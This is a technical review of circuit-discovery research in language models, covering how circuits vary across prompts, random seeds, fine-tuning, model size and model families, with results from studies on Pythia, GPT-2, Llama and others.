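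A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. Wu and colleagues found one circuit on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another on "The teachers the parent". The two overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. With only that prompt's own circuit intact, the margin fell to 7 points. With only the senators circuit intact, the wrong form was 22 points more probable than the right one. The swap did much less harm on the senators prompt, where the teachers circuit kept 26 points of a 35-point margin.

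They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task. An intervention that works on the tested templates may therefore fail on a new one.

Wu and colleagues compared small dense and sparse code-writing models and found that the sparse ones still used different circuits for different templates. They tested sparse models because a model with few nonzero weights might have to reuse one circuit for every template. The average overlap between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Allowing fewer nonzero weights increased this overlap, but it also increased the overlap between unrelated tasks, so each part of the model may simply have been used for more tasks.

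### One circuit, several mechanisms

The usual search averages over all the prompts and returns one circuit, so it cannot reveal that a model does a task in two ways. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated the problem by deliberately mixing addition with entity binding, in which the model reads something like "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what is in box D. They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

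| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It is mostly a merger of the other two, with only 2% of its edges appearing in neither. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture would see a faithful circuit and might well look for a single algorithm behind it. Llama 3.1 8B has on the order of a million edges, so a 5% circuit has tens of thousands, more than enough to contain two mechanisms.

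Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. For 136 pairs of variants, they checked whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other.

| Outcome | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
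| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth. Overlap between these position circuits fell steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. In contrast, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants.

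The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is more ambiguous, since one circuit may contain everything the other needs plus something extra. For example, a circuit for sentences with three people might also handle sentences with two.

Their remedy is to sort the prompts before searching:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
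3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar ones.
4. Run the ordinary circuit search on each group.

Clustering cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. In GPT-2 small, it produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also put the two variants in different groups in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. However, different circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of those seven pairs, compared with two when Rai and colleagues grouped the prompts at random. On the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently beat random grouping.

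They also set the number of groups the algorithm made within a task to the number of variants, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know. Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems about right.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

Different circuits can also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task by varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the same five words again, then has to produce the target. The task doesn't depend on what the words mean or how common they are.

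They sorted lowercase words into four bands by how often the words occur in Pythia's training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They generated three independent datasets for each condition and ran ACDC on each dataset in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

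At first sight, the circuits seemed to specialise. Those for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
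| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The differences between the columns are statistically reliable but tiny, and both numbers are strikingly low in the larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, two searches on the same band that differed only in the random choice of words gave circuits with an overlap of 0.385. Yet a circuit from one dataset did just as well on another from the same band. Across the five models, its accuracy on the other dataset was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own.

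Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for specialisation directly by taking the "universal core", the edges that appeared in all five conditions, and adding the edges found in only one band's circuit. If these extra edges were specialised for rare words, they should help more on rare words than on common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the other models, 81% to 96% carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

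The universal core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, is too small to match the full circuit's accuracy, at least in large models. It kept 71% of that accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Including all edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M. A plausible reading is that a large model has several interchangeable routes and each search picks some of them. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions would then remove most of the routes, while requiring only three would keep enough for the circuit to work.

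The core is also consistent with earlier research, which traced copying to previous-token heads working with induction heads. Both types are over-represented in the core of the larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, the core includes all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern.

Some of the evidence is weaker. In one test, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another band. In models with more than 70M parameters, the output followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the result was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. But they report this for the layer where the replacement worked best, which was close to the end in several models. By then the stream may already hold the answer, so replacing it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model had computed it.

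Transfer between bands was also imperfect. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on the more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the others. Their smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supports this explanation, because rare-word circuits were not consistently larger in that experiment and the asymmetry reversed in four of five models. Band-specific edges kept 94% to 99% of their benefit when transferred to other bands.

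### Would the tests notice a real difference?

A negative result like this needs a positive control, a case where the mechanisms really do differ and the tests should detect the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues built one by training ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the rest of it and give a memorised answer.

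Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs did the reverse. So the researchers knew before any circuit search that the two rules used different parts of these six models.

The procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with a carry-over of about −6%. This is good evidence that the procedure can detect large differences, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle ones, particularly in big pretrained models, where nobody can check the answer beforehand.

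ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt at once. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the transfer test would not detect the difference.

Together with the work by Rai and colleagues, these results make overlap look like a poor guide to whether two circuits are interchangeable. The Pythia-1.4B circuits were largely interchangeable with an overlap of 0.37, while the variants for which neither circuit transferred had a higher median overlap of 0.45. The models and search methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but running each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than measuring overlap. Shared components don't prove a common mechanism either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same name mover head keeps its general role but carries different internal signals for different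 templates.

### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

Bayat Makou and colleagues say many studies would have missed this because of how they test circuits. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, but not A's edges to heads C and D. An edge-level test keeps only the connection from A to B and corrupts the other two. A source-level test keeps all of A's outgoing edges, including the two that the search rejected.

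In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core's accuracy was about 12% when scored at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. Source-level scoring therefore makes a core that can barely do the task look almost perfect, and it hides any differences between circuits that share the same components.

The 85-point difference applies to this deliberately stripped-down core, and a complete circuit's score has less room for inflation. Still, the difference is much larger than the effect of most choices of search method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already found that the indirect-object circuit scores differently depending on whether nodes or edges are ablated. A source-level score is fine for a claim about which components matter, but a paper that claims particular connections matter should test those connections.

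### When several explanations fit equally well

More data would remove some of the variation, such as when an edge appears in only some of the circuits because its average effect is uncertain. But if two different explanations both fit perfectly, no amount of data of the same kind can distinguish them, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Suppose a tiny network should output "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs, X and Y, is on. It has four hidden units and outputs "yes" if the sum of their values is above 0.5.

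| Unit | Active when | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one input is on | +1 |
| 2 | Both inputs are on | −1 |
| 3 | Only X is on | +1 |
| 4 | Only Y is on | +1 |

Units 1 and 2 give the right answer on every input when units 3 and 4 are set to zero, and the reverse is also true. The first pair computes "at least one, but not both", and the second computes "only X, or only Y". The two circuits share no parts and use different algorithms, but both are perfectly faithful. The network uses both pairs, so a paper that presented either one as the mechanism would be wrong.

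Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is common in small networks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained networks on Boolean functions like this one and exhaustively searched the candidate explanations. They tried both of the usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then work out its algorithm, or to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Both gave many valid explanations. Single networks had several error-free circuits, single circuits had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

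Nobody can run an exhaustive search of this kind on a language model. The Pythia results are consistent with the same problem at a larger scale, but they don't prove it. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the variety comes from several independent pathways in the model and how much from the search choosing between near-equivalent edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard likewise caution that sampling noise can produce unstable circuits in their bootstraps even when a unique answer exists.

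*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only small ones. In overdetermination, the more common problem in circuit searches, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, as in the example above. The remedy is more targeted interventions, such as removing both pairs of units at once.

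### Testing the method on a random network

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so some came out positive by chance.

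Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example using BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal values correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those values beat chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons addresses the correlations, but the classifier's result is harder to address because even a random network preserves some information about the words in its input.

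The paper also cites a result about causal abstraction from Sutter and colleagues (2025). In causal abstraction, a researcher matches each step of a proposed algorithm to some part of the network, then checks whether changing that part alters the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues found that such methods can produce explanations even for random networks, which can happen when the matching is flexible enough to compute the algorithm itself.

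The proposed safeguard is to also run the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and to count a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. Researchers can also reset a single block of layers to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, or analyse a partly trained copy of the model to see whether the result was already there early in training. When researchers applied the test with fully random weights to trained classifiers, some findings disappeared and others shrank considerably.

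The closest existing test for circuits is Shi and colleagues' comparison with random circuits. They take the random circuits from the trained model, so the comparison tests whether the search beats a random choice of edges, but not whether the same search would find an equally impressive circuit in a network that had learned nothing.

The paper calls this kind of check a low bar. The check also does not address overdetermination, because either pair of units in the four-unit example would easily outperform a random network.

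### Pooling searches and certifying the result

The simplest response to an unstable search is to run it several times. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on independent samples, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Pooling their three searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repeating the search with ACDC takes a lot of compute, since their 75 circuits took roughly 736 GPU-hours. And if different prompts require different mechanisms, pooling will merge them, as a single search does.

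*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a guarantee. Its method, which works with any search algorithm, deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs the search on the remainder, and repeats this many times. Each run counts as a vote for or against every component. The method includes a component in the circuit if the share of votes for it is above a threshold, and excludes it if the share against it is above the same threshold. Otherwise the method abstains, which in practice leaves the component out.

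Suppose the deletion probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 90%, and someone replaces four examples in the dataset. With probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, a run deletes all four, and the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. The replacement can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 34 percentage points. A component with more than 90% keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the number of changes the guarantee covers is

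r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

which is 4 in this case. The same holds for adding or removing examples. Since the shares are estimates from a finite number of runs, the guarantee comes with a stated level of confidence.

Anani and colleagues ask whether the search would return the same circuit from a slightly different dataset, whereas Hadad and colleagues use proofs to check whether a fixed circuit keeps matching the network.

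They tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small, and reported circuits that were often smaller and more accurate than the ordinary ones. In an image model's circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. On unusual images, accuracy rose by up to 56%. On the language tasks, circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at the same accuracy or better. These figures are best cases, but it makes sense that components which depend on a handful of examples would also fail on new images.

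The guarantee covers only four changes, which is few in a dataset of a thousand prompts, and a fresh sample or a new template changes every prompt. A higher deletion probability would cover more changes but leave each search with fewer examples, and at 0.9 each search already uses only a tenth of the dataset. Stability is not evidence that a circuit is correct, because a search that returned the same edges whatever the data would get a perfect certificate. The certificate also applies to only one set of trained weights, so a retrained copy of the model would need its own.

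## Does a circuit survive retraining, fine-tuning or a change of size?

The general method a model uses for a task often survives retraining, fine-tuning or a change of size, but the attention heads and edges that carry it out often change. Whether a circuit counts as surviving therefore depends on how much has to stay the same, and papers use different standards. Most of the evidence comes from simple tasks, and much of it from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

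### What counts as the same circuit

Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If two copies of a model start training from different random seeds, head 1 of layer 3 need not do the same job in both. A list of the heads that find the indirect object in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't yet describe any other model.

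Trott lists five ways the components of two models might correspond. They might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. Trott treats doing the same job as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the rest as extra evidence.

The studies in this section make claims of four different strengths, which the table lists from strongest to weakest. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which are about the same size, meet one of these standards but miss another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes the circuit in Pythia-160M.

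| Claim | Does it hold for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M? |
|---|---|
| The same components do the task | The question makes no sense here, because the models come from separate training runs |
| Components with the same roles do it | Partly. Both have name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate token heads |
| The models use the same algorithm | Broadly. Both detect the repeated name, steer the name movers away from it and copy the other name |
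| The same intervention has the same result | Yes, in at least one case. Disrupting the S-inhibition heads turns the name movers' attention towards the repeated name |

Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of an earlier word that the model is already likely to output, hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help it in Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues class GPT-2 small's negative name movers as heads of this type, and these lower the score of the right name. In Pythia, both names are strong candidates by the time the copy suppression heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one. They also work without input from the S-inhibition heads, which gives Pythia a second route to the answer. Whether the two models still share an algorithm depends on how coarsely one describes it.

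The weakest claim can hold even when the location differs between models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice. Intervening on a limited set of directions in the model's internal values reversed the answer in all six models tested, including three sizes of GPT-2. But in GPT-2 small, 13 directions at the second mention of the repeated name were enough, while GPT-2 medium needed 64. In GPT-2 large, neither that position nor the end of the sentence was enough by itself.

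### Training the same model again

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much a model's attention heads depend on the random seed. They used 26 small GPT-style architectures, which differed in depth, number of heads, optimiser and whether they had MLPs. They trained 50 copies of each architecture with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each of the 12-layer ones, which match GPT-2 small at 124 million parameters.

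They matched heads between copies in four steps:

1. Run the same 100 prompts through two copies and record each head's attention pattern, meaning how much each token attends to each earlier one.
2. Compare a head in the first copy with every head in the same layer of the second. The cosine similarity is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Average it over the prompts.
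3. Keep the score of the best match.
4. Repeat this with all the other copies and average the best scores.

If a head's best match scores 0.9 in one copy and 0.7 in another, its stability is 0.8.

In one eight-layer model, heads averaged a stability of 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer was generally around the middle in the eight- and 12-layer architectures, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was bigger in deeper architectures. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

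Part of the dip may come from how heads are matched. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same layer and found that those in early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer are alike, any of them will be a good match, and the layer will score well even if no specific head has recurred. This makes a high score easier to get in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

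The researchers then removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Unstable heads tended to matter more in deeper layers than in early ones. This would be a problem for circuit research, since the heads most worth explaining would be among the least likely to recur. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so this is the weakest of their findings.

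Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, made heads more stable. Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a common optimiser, with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the ordinary update. AdamW clearly improved stability in the deeper models and in all those without MLPs, and barely changed how well the models predicted text. It may help by limiting the growth of the weights, since layers with larger query weights were less stable. Developers of large models commonly use AdamW, so the results with plain Adam may overstate the problem for these models.

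The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads that write to it, which might explain how copies with different heads produce similar outputs. However, Bali and colleagues measured the stream with a different similarity score, which ignores rotations of the internal space, so the scores for the stream and the heads are not directly comparable.

Two heads with similar attention patterns can do different jobs, because the patterns show where a head reads from but not what it writes. In GPT-2 small, for example, name movers and negative name movers both attend to names but have opposite effects on the output. A poor match between heads doesn't prove that a circuit has disappeared, because several heads could divide the same work differently in each copy of the model. Bali and colleagues did not search for circuits, so their results show that individual heads vary, but not how much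 the algorithms vary.

The models with two to eight layers were trained on only 2 billion tokens. In Pythia, induction heads form at about that point, so training may have ended before the heads in some of these models had settled. This is less likely for the 12-layer models, which were trained on 9 billion tokens, but there were only five copies of each.

Trott's own experiment looked at a simpler target, heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens in all four sizes. The location of the heads was less predictable than the timing. In Pythia-14M, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

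The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because any two curves that start flat, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. The curves for larger models began rising slightly earlier and peaked higher. Trott, too, measured only attention, not what the heads contribute to the output.

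### More training and larger models

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Individual heads changed roles while performance stayed steady. One head in Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head helped the model continue sequences such as 11, 12, but lost that behaviour near the end of training, as a head in the last layer became better at it.

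To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, they tested each step of the indirect-object circuit, from detecting the repeated name to the final effect of the name movers and copy suppression heads on the output. They ablated each step's heads and divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating every head that could have contributed at that point. A share of 100% would mean that no other heads mattered. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

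This is good evidence that the known route persists, even though different heads carry it at different times. A share of 50% still leaves a lot for other heads to do, and the test doesn't show what they do. The test also covers only one algorithm, for a task that every model above 70 million parameters learned. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show different trends.

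Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Across four tasks, the correlation between a model's size and the number of nodes in its circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. So even if a small model's circuit correctly describes the roles in a larger model's circuit, it may leave out many of the components that perform them.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already studied a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 attention heads. They asked how it converts the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. They found that 45 nodes (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the six topics they chose, all of which Chinchilla did well on.

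The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads match on something like "the second item in a list". They compressed what the heads match on to three dimensions. With the usual labels A to D, the compressed version worked as well as the full one, but with random letters such as O, E, B and P, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. So the explanation is partly right, but the heads also depend on the specific letters.

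The Chinchilla study didn't test whether algorithms persist across model sizes, though Shao and colleagues cite it as evidence that they can. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, but the 7-billion-parameter model did so only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, so it had no working circuit to compare. The study shows instead that the search methods can work on a large model.

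### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights, so it makes sense to ask whether the same heads still do the task afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this on entity tracking, which is similar to the entity-binding task that Rai and colleagues used. The model has to say which of seven objects is in a given box.

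A circuit found in Llama-7B has 72 heads. Some locate the relevant object, others pass its position to the end of the prompt, and a final group uses that position to retrieve the object. The same 72 heads were then tested, without any adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. The last column is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Ratio |
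|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trained | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The old circuit clearly survives, and in the two arithmetic models it even outperforms the whole of Llama-7B. But when Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. So more than half of the heads in the new circuits were additions, although they seemed to play the same roles as the original heads.

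To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the output of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the output of only the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This is stronger evidence of continuity than the ratios in the table, because it would not work if the two models encoded the information in incompatible ways. The fetching heads may not be the only part that improved, because their output also reflects any improvement in the positional information they receive.

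Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that results like this depend on choosing a task the base model can already do. They fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly, such as adding and subtracting or finding the least common multiple, and searched for circuits during fine-tuning. On three of these tasks, the circuit's edges changed at two to three times the rate of its nodes. They conclude that fine-tuning can rewire a circuit as well as add to it.

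The two findings may be compatible, because Prakash and colleagues tested whether heads survived and would not have detected new connections between them. The reported rates of edge change may also be too high. Repeating a search on an unchanged model often produces different edges. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured how their circuits respond to altered prompts, but they did not subtract the variation between repeated searches from their rate of change.

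A newer test covers instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contains a number from a slot machine, followed by a factual question with nine possible answers. They kept the top 5% of edges in each model.

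The base and instruction-tuned circuits shared 64% to 66% of their edges, but swapping them could greatly reduce faithfulness on prompts with a low number. In the base Qwen model, the model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.917, while the circuit from the instruction-tuned version scored only 0.291. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the swap lowered faithfulness from 0.408 to 0.166, though the original circuit was already poor. On prompts with a high number, circuits often transferred much better between versions.

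Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared only slightly more of their edges, 66% to 71%, yet they transferred with little loss. Overlap was again a poor predictor of whether one circuit could replace another. Owusu and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a circuit to change a model's behaviour may need to recheck the circuit after further training.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

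If circuits keep some common structure across sizes, a small model's circuit should help to predict a larger one's. Shao and colleagues developed Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment to do this. It starts from an importance score for every head and MLP in the small model and multiplies these scores by a learned matrix to get a score for every head and MLP in the large one:

predicted scores = small model's scores × matrix

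For Llama-3 1B and 3B, the matrix has 528 rows and 700 columns. A sigmoid converts each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the component's clean value to keep, and the rest comes from the corrupted prompt.

Suppose the small model has two components, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the large model has three components. If the rows of the matrix are (3, 0, −2) and (0, 2, 1), the predicted scores are 2.7, 0.2 and −1.7. The sigmoid turns these into about 0.94, 0.55 and 0.15, so the first component in the large model would keep about 94% of its clean value and the third about 15%.

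Training adjusts the matrix to bring the large model's output under this mixture close to its normal output, with a penalty for keeping too much. It never uses a reference circuit for the large model. To test the method on an unseen task, Shao and colleagues trained the matrix on the other tasks, computed the small model's scores on the unseen one, and ranked the large model's components by their predicted scores. They compared this ranking with direct attribution, which estimates each component's importance in the large model itself.

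| Task, Llama-3 1B to 3B | Direct attribution | Prediction on the unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The scores are CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve. A random matrix scores 0.25, the same as a ranking whose circuits have zero faithfulness until they include the whole model. The two largest circuit sizes in MIB are half the model and all of it, so for such a ranking faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 between those sizes, and the area under the curve is a triangle of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

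Direct attribution essentially failed on addition and subtraction, and the prediction's lead comes entirely from these two tasks. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averages 0.44 and the prediction averages 0.41.

Direct attribution, which Shao and colleagues call the "upper bound", is only another estimate, and not a particularly good one here. A prediction that beats it gives a better ranking than one particular search did, but this doesn't show that the prediction matches the large model's true circuit, or that the two models share one. The comparison also favours the prediction in one respect, because its matrix was trained on the large model's faithfulness, while attribution only estimates importance from gradients.

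The matrix might also have learned which components of the large model are useful for almost any task. Shao and colleagues checked this by shuffling the small model's scores before making the prediction. The result fell to about 0.25 on subtraction and the harder science questions, so the small model's scores matter there. But it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40 on the easier science questions, and from 0.31 to 0.28 on indirect objects. Most of the modest success on those two tasks therefore seems not to depend on which components matter in the small model.

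The averages for other pairs of models look worse:

| Models | Direct attribution | Prediction on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

In Shao and colleagues' Llama-3 results, the prediction scored about the same for the 8B model as for the 3B model. The main difference was that direct attribution worked much better on the 8B model. For Llama-3, their conclusion that transfer weakens as the size gap grows therefore holds only relative to direct attribution. The stronger attribution result on the 8B model also counts against their suggestion that the prediction can outperform direct attribution because attribution gives cleaner results on smaller models. For Qwen-2.5, the predictions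 were barely better than random at any size gap.

The prediction from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium failed most clearly on the indirect-object task. It scored 0.25, no better than a random matrix, while direct attribution on GPT-2 medium scored 1.42. The two models belong to the same family, and researchers know more about GPT-2 small's circuit for this task than for any other.

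## Does a circuit carry over to another model family?

Some kinds of component recur across model families, and the general method models use for a task can recur too. Researchers usually have to find the circuit itself again, because different heads and layers perform the task, and sometimes different types of head matter most. Transfer between families is a harder test than retraining or enlarging a model, since families can also differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer.

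### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the expectation that circuits recur across models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for image-recognition networks as one of three "deliberately speculative" claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." One example was a family of curve-detecting neurons, which the researchers had found in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully.

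*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) quotes Olah's team on why the hypothesis that different models form analogous features and circuits matters. If it is true in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of features and look for them in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models and hope that those stop changing every year. Olsson and colleagues add that research on language models often assumes a related but different claim, that different models have heads with the same attention patterns.

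### Parts that recur

The best-known part that recurs across models is the induction head. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text and the model reads "Harry" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises its logit, the model's score for it as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues run a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. Tom Lieberum applied the same test to public models and found likely induction heads in both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

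It is harder to show what these heads contribute. Olsson and colleagues argue that they may account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Ablations strongly support this in small models without MLPs, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe attention heads that map an item in an ordered list to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". Their test uses a head's weights instead of its attention pattern. They pass a token through the embedding, the first MLP layer, the head's copying weights and the output matrix, then check whether the next item scores higher than every other item on the list. To count as a successor head, a head must pass for more than half the tokens in eight lists. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million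 to 12 billion parameters.

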